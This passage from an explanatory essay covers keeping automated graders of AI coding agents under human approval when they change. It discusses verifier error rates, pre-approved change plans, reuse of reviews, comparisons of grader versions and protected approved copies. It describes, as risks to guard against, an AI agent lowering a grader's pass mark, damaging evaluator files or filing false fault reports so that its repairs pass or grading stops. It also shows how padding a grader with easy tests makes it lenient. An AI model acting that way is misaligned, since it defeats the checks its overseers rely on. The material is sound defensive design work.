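On tasks in which agents serve airline customers, a language model acting as a judge had a strength of 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.00 because the 80 attempts came from only 20 tasks. Another verifier had nearly the same strength, 0.67, but wrongly accepted 21% of the failed attempts, compared with 10% for the model, though 20 tasks are too few to establish that difference. A company that worries mainly about bad repairs should therefore set a separate limit on wrong acceptances. To show with 95% confidence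 that this rate is at most 5%, the grader must reject 59 different bad repairs without a mistake. A grader with a 5% rate would do this with a probability of only 0.95^59, or about 4.8%.

This approach still requires detecting changes. Once a verifier's model or settings change, Wang and Qi treat its strength as unmeasured and require a human to approve whatever it would have judged.

### Approving a range of changes beforehand

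The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

Zhang and Zhang propose something similar for the authority of AI agents that change during use. Each grant of authority lists the kinds of change after which it remains in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent is only asking to do something it could do before. The grant also has a fixed ceiling, B. If the system proposes authority P for the agent, the agent gets only P ∩ B, the part of P within the ceiling. Good results can earn the agent more authority below the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. They prove that the agent can't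 exceed the ceiling, provided an external monitor checks every action, judges its possible effects correctly, and is out of the agent's reach.

The billing reviewer might approve the addition of new tests in advance, provided nobody removes a test or alters the pass mark. Even under those conditions, new tests can make the grader more lenient. Take the earlier split of seven points for the tests and three for the judge model, and suppose a repair earns the seven in proportion to the share of tests it passes. A repair that fails three of ten tests earns 4.9 of the seven points. Even with full marks from the judge model, its total of 7.9 is below the pass mark of 8. If somebody adds 90 tests so easy that every repair passes them, the same repair fails three of 100, and it passes with a total of 9.79.

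A company that approves changes in advance therefore has to trust the reviewer to foresee how the permitted changes will combine. It must also trust the program that decides whether an edit fits the plan.

### Reusing part of a review

*Matoi* proposes a way to keep an earlier analysis for as long as the things it depends on are unchanged. In its main example, a support agent plans a refund of $73. The system has to repeat its analysis of the refund's effects if the amount changes, but not if somebody changes the colour theme of a dashboard. Let D be the inputs that the analysis depends on, X₀ the state of the system at the time of the analysis, and Xₜ its state now. The system may reuse the analysis if it is still valid in other respects and

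Xₜ restricted to D = X₀ restricted to D

Permission is separate from whether the analysis is correct. If the company lowers its refund limit to $40, the analysis of the $73 refund is still correct, but the agent is no longer allowed to make that refund.

The billing reviewer could divide her evidence in the same way. Her trials of the tax tests depend on the script, the invoices and the libraries, while her trials of the judge depend on the rubric, the prompt and the model. If the rubric were edited, she would repeat the trials of the judge and check how the marks combine, but keep her evidence about the tax tests.

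This works only if each list of dependencies is complete. *Matoi* gives the example of a hidden setting that makes an agent export customer data. If the setting isn't in D, the system can't distinguish a run that exports the data from one that doesn't, and signing the analysis doesn't help. The company would have to find every dependency separately for each part of the evidence.

The measured savings are small. In *Matoi*'s closest comparison, reuse cut the total cost by 3.49% in one programming language and 1.79% in another, and for five of the twelve groups of cases in each language, the results were compatible with no saving at all. Those experiments concern the actions of scripted agents, where the analysis is cheap. *Matoi* also gives a break-even condition for comparing selective reuse with a check of the whole state:

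(h_d − h_s) × A > V_d − V_s

A is the cost of a new analysis. The two values of h are the shares of cases in which selective reuse and the whole-state check each avoid a new analysis. The two values of V are the costs of the checks.

Human review makes A much larger. With one digest for the whole evaluator, every edit requires a new review, so h_s is zero. If the company could reuse its evidence for half of the 40 edits, it would save an average of 15 minutes per edit. If maintaining the lists took an extra five minutes per edit, the company would still save almost seven hours a month. This calculation leaves out the harm from an incomplete list.

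### A procedure for re-approval

A company can also keep the strict rule and make each review shorter. Software can collect most of the evidence before the reviewer opens the files:

1. Show every difference between the edited evaluator and the last version that a person approved.
2. Run both versions on the same stored repairs and list every repair whose verdict changes.
3. Run the new version on a protected set of repairs whose correct verdicts people have already established.
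4. If the reviewer approves, store a new record with the new digest and a digest of this evidence.

Small edits make the first step easier, and they may also work better when an AI agent repairs the evaluator. In *VeriEvolve* (2026), an agent rewriting one evaluator from scratch failed to include a necessary check in four attempts. When the researchers gave it a good and a bad example and allowed only a local change, it produced the check in two to three attempts.

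For the second step, Pu and colleagues recommend testing the same frozen snapshots under both versions of the evaluator. If the company compared March's repairs under the old grader with April's under the new one, it couldn't tell whether the repairs or the grader had changed. Here is a possible result for 200 stored repairs:

| | New version accepts | New version rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Old version accepts | 114 | 6 |
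| Old version rejects | 6 | 74 |

The pass rate is 60% under both versions, although 12 verdicts have changed. The reviewer should read those 12 repairs. Similarly, when Wang and Qi changed an agent's instructions, 18 results changed from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, so the average hardly moved.

Because the judge model's verdicts can vary from run to run, the company should also run the old version twice and count how many change by chance. Wang and Qi did this with their unchanged agent and found different outcomes on 8% of tasks.

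Even if no verdict changes, the edit could still affect repairs unlike the stored ones, so the reviewer also needs to see the edit itself. For a corrected comment, she might need three minutes to check a one-line difference and 200 identical verdicts. If 25 of the 40 monthly edits are this simple and the other 15 take half an hour each, the total review time falls from 20 hours to just under nine, and a person still approves every edit.

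The comparison shows where two versions disagree but not which one is right, and both may have the same fault. Pu and colleagues say establishing validity requires a reference independent of the process that produced the change. In *VeriEvolve*, a separate check rejected one of 36 results that the system's own evaluators had accepted. The company should keep its reference repairs where neither the coding agent nor the evaluator's author can read or change them.

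*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a system in which agents and their evaluators change together, uses a fixed reference in this way. It compares the current evaluator with its challengers on a set of labelled examples. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on this set, and suppose every estimate of Q is within η of the true value. If the new evaluator has the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

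If each estimate can be off by three percentage points, the new evaluator could still be six points worse than the old one. This error disappears if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same repair and the company runs it on the whole set. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* can also reward a new evaluator for rejecting a pool of hostile examples that its predecessor accepted. The billing company should likewise add to its set every bad repair that the old grader accepted.

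A new judge model needs special care because it may ignore part of an unchanged rubric. In the case Wang and Qi studied, the model in use gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the examples were, and reported no error. Two larger models responded to the imbalance in the same inputs. Wang and Qi suggest deleting the information the judge is supposed to assess and checking that its score changes. They also recommend testing whether each setting takes effect, since three of theirs didn't. One of their company's systems removed a required output format from requests without warning.

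A new evaluator may also overturn conclusions based on the old one. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recalculated results from stored evidence under several possible versions of each evaluator. In all three randomly drawn cases that it completed, the winner depended on which version was used. Three cases are too few to show how common this is. In other cases, some conclusions held while others changed. If the billing company chose its coding agent because of the old grader's marks, it should recalculate that comparison separately.

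### While the evaluator waits for review

The coding agent keeps submitting repairs while the reviewer works. The company has three main ways to handle them:

| Policy until re-approval | If the agent has lowered the pass mark | If an engineer has added the missing euro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all automatic verdicts | People read every repair | People read every repair |
| Run the edited evaluator | The lower pass mark takes effect | The new tests take effect without a review |
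| Run a protected copy of the approved version | The edit has no effect | Euro faults can still pass |

Refusing automatic verdicts protects the product, but it lets anyone who can damage the file stop the grading. At 33 repairs a day and half an hour each, one changed character would force people to spend more than 16 hours a day reading repairs. Managers under that pressure might switch off the check.

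If the edited evaluator is run, an agent can benefit by lowering the pass mark. Restoring the old version later doesn't fully fix this. When Wang and Qi deployed three edited sets of instructions, the edits altered the results of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and restoring the old instructions couldn't undo results that users would already have received.

With a protected copy, the files that engineers and agents edit are only a draft. The checker hashes the protected copy, confirms that the company hasn't withdrawn its approval, and runs that copy. Grading continues even if the agent damages the draft, so the agent gains nothing by doing so.

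The company has to save this copy, along with its libraries and settings, at the time of approval. Asking an AI agent to reconstruct the old version later works less well. In Wang and Qi's experiment, restoring saved instructions brought an agent's behaviour back to normal, but three attempts to regenerate them left about 16% more tasks with different outcomes than chance would explain. The experiment tested an agent's instructions rather than an evaluator, and it used different sets of tasks for the two methods. A hosted judge model is harder to protect because the company can't save a copy of it.

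The approved copy is no longer safe to use once it has a known fault. If the edit adds the missing euro tests, for example, running the old version will let more euro errors through. The company can then avoid the affected use, as OpenSSL advises for its certified module, by having people read any repair that could affect euro invoices and leaving the rest to the old grader. If nobody can reliably tell which repairs could affect euro invoices, the company should withdraw the old version. Only a person should be able to declare such a fault, because otherwise the agent could stop the grading with a false report.

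If a correction is urgent, the company can use the new version at the advisory level after a short review and keep it there until the full review is finished.

Waiting repairs also need an accurate status. Wang and Qi's platform records three outcomes: accepted, rejected, and refused because something needed for the decision is missing. If the billing system reported a waiting repair as failed, the agent might rewrite a good repair.

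A protected copy also removes some of the pressure to finish the review, so a useful correction could wait in the queue for months while the old grader keeps running. The company should set a deadline for each review and move the old grader to the advisory level if the reviewer misses it.
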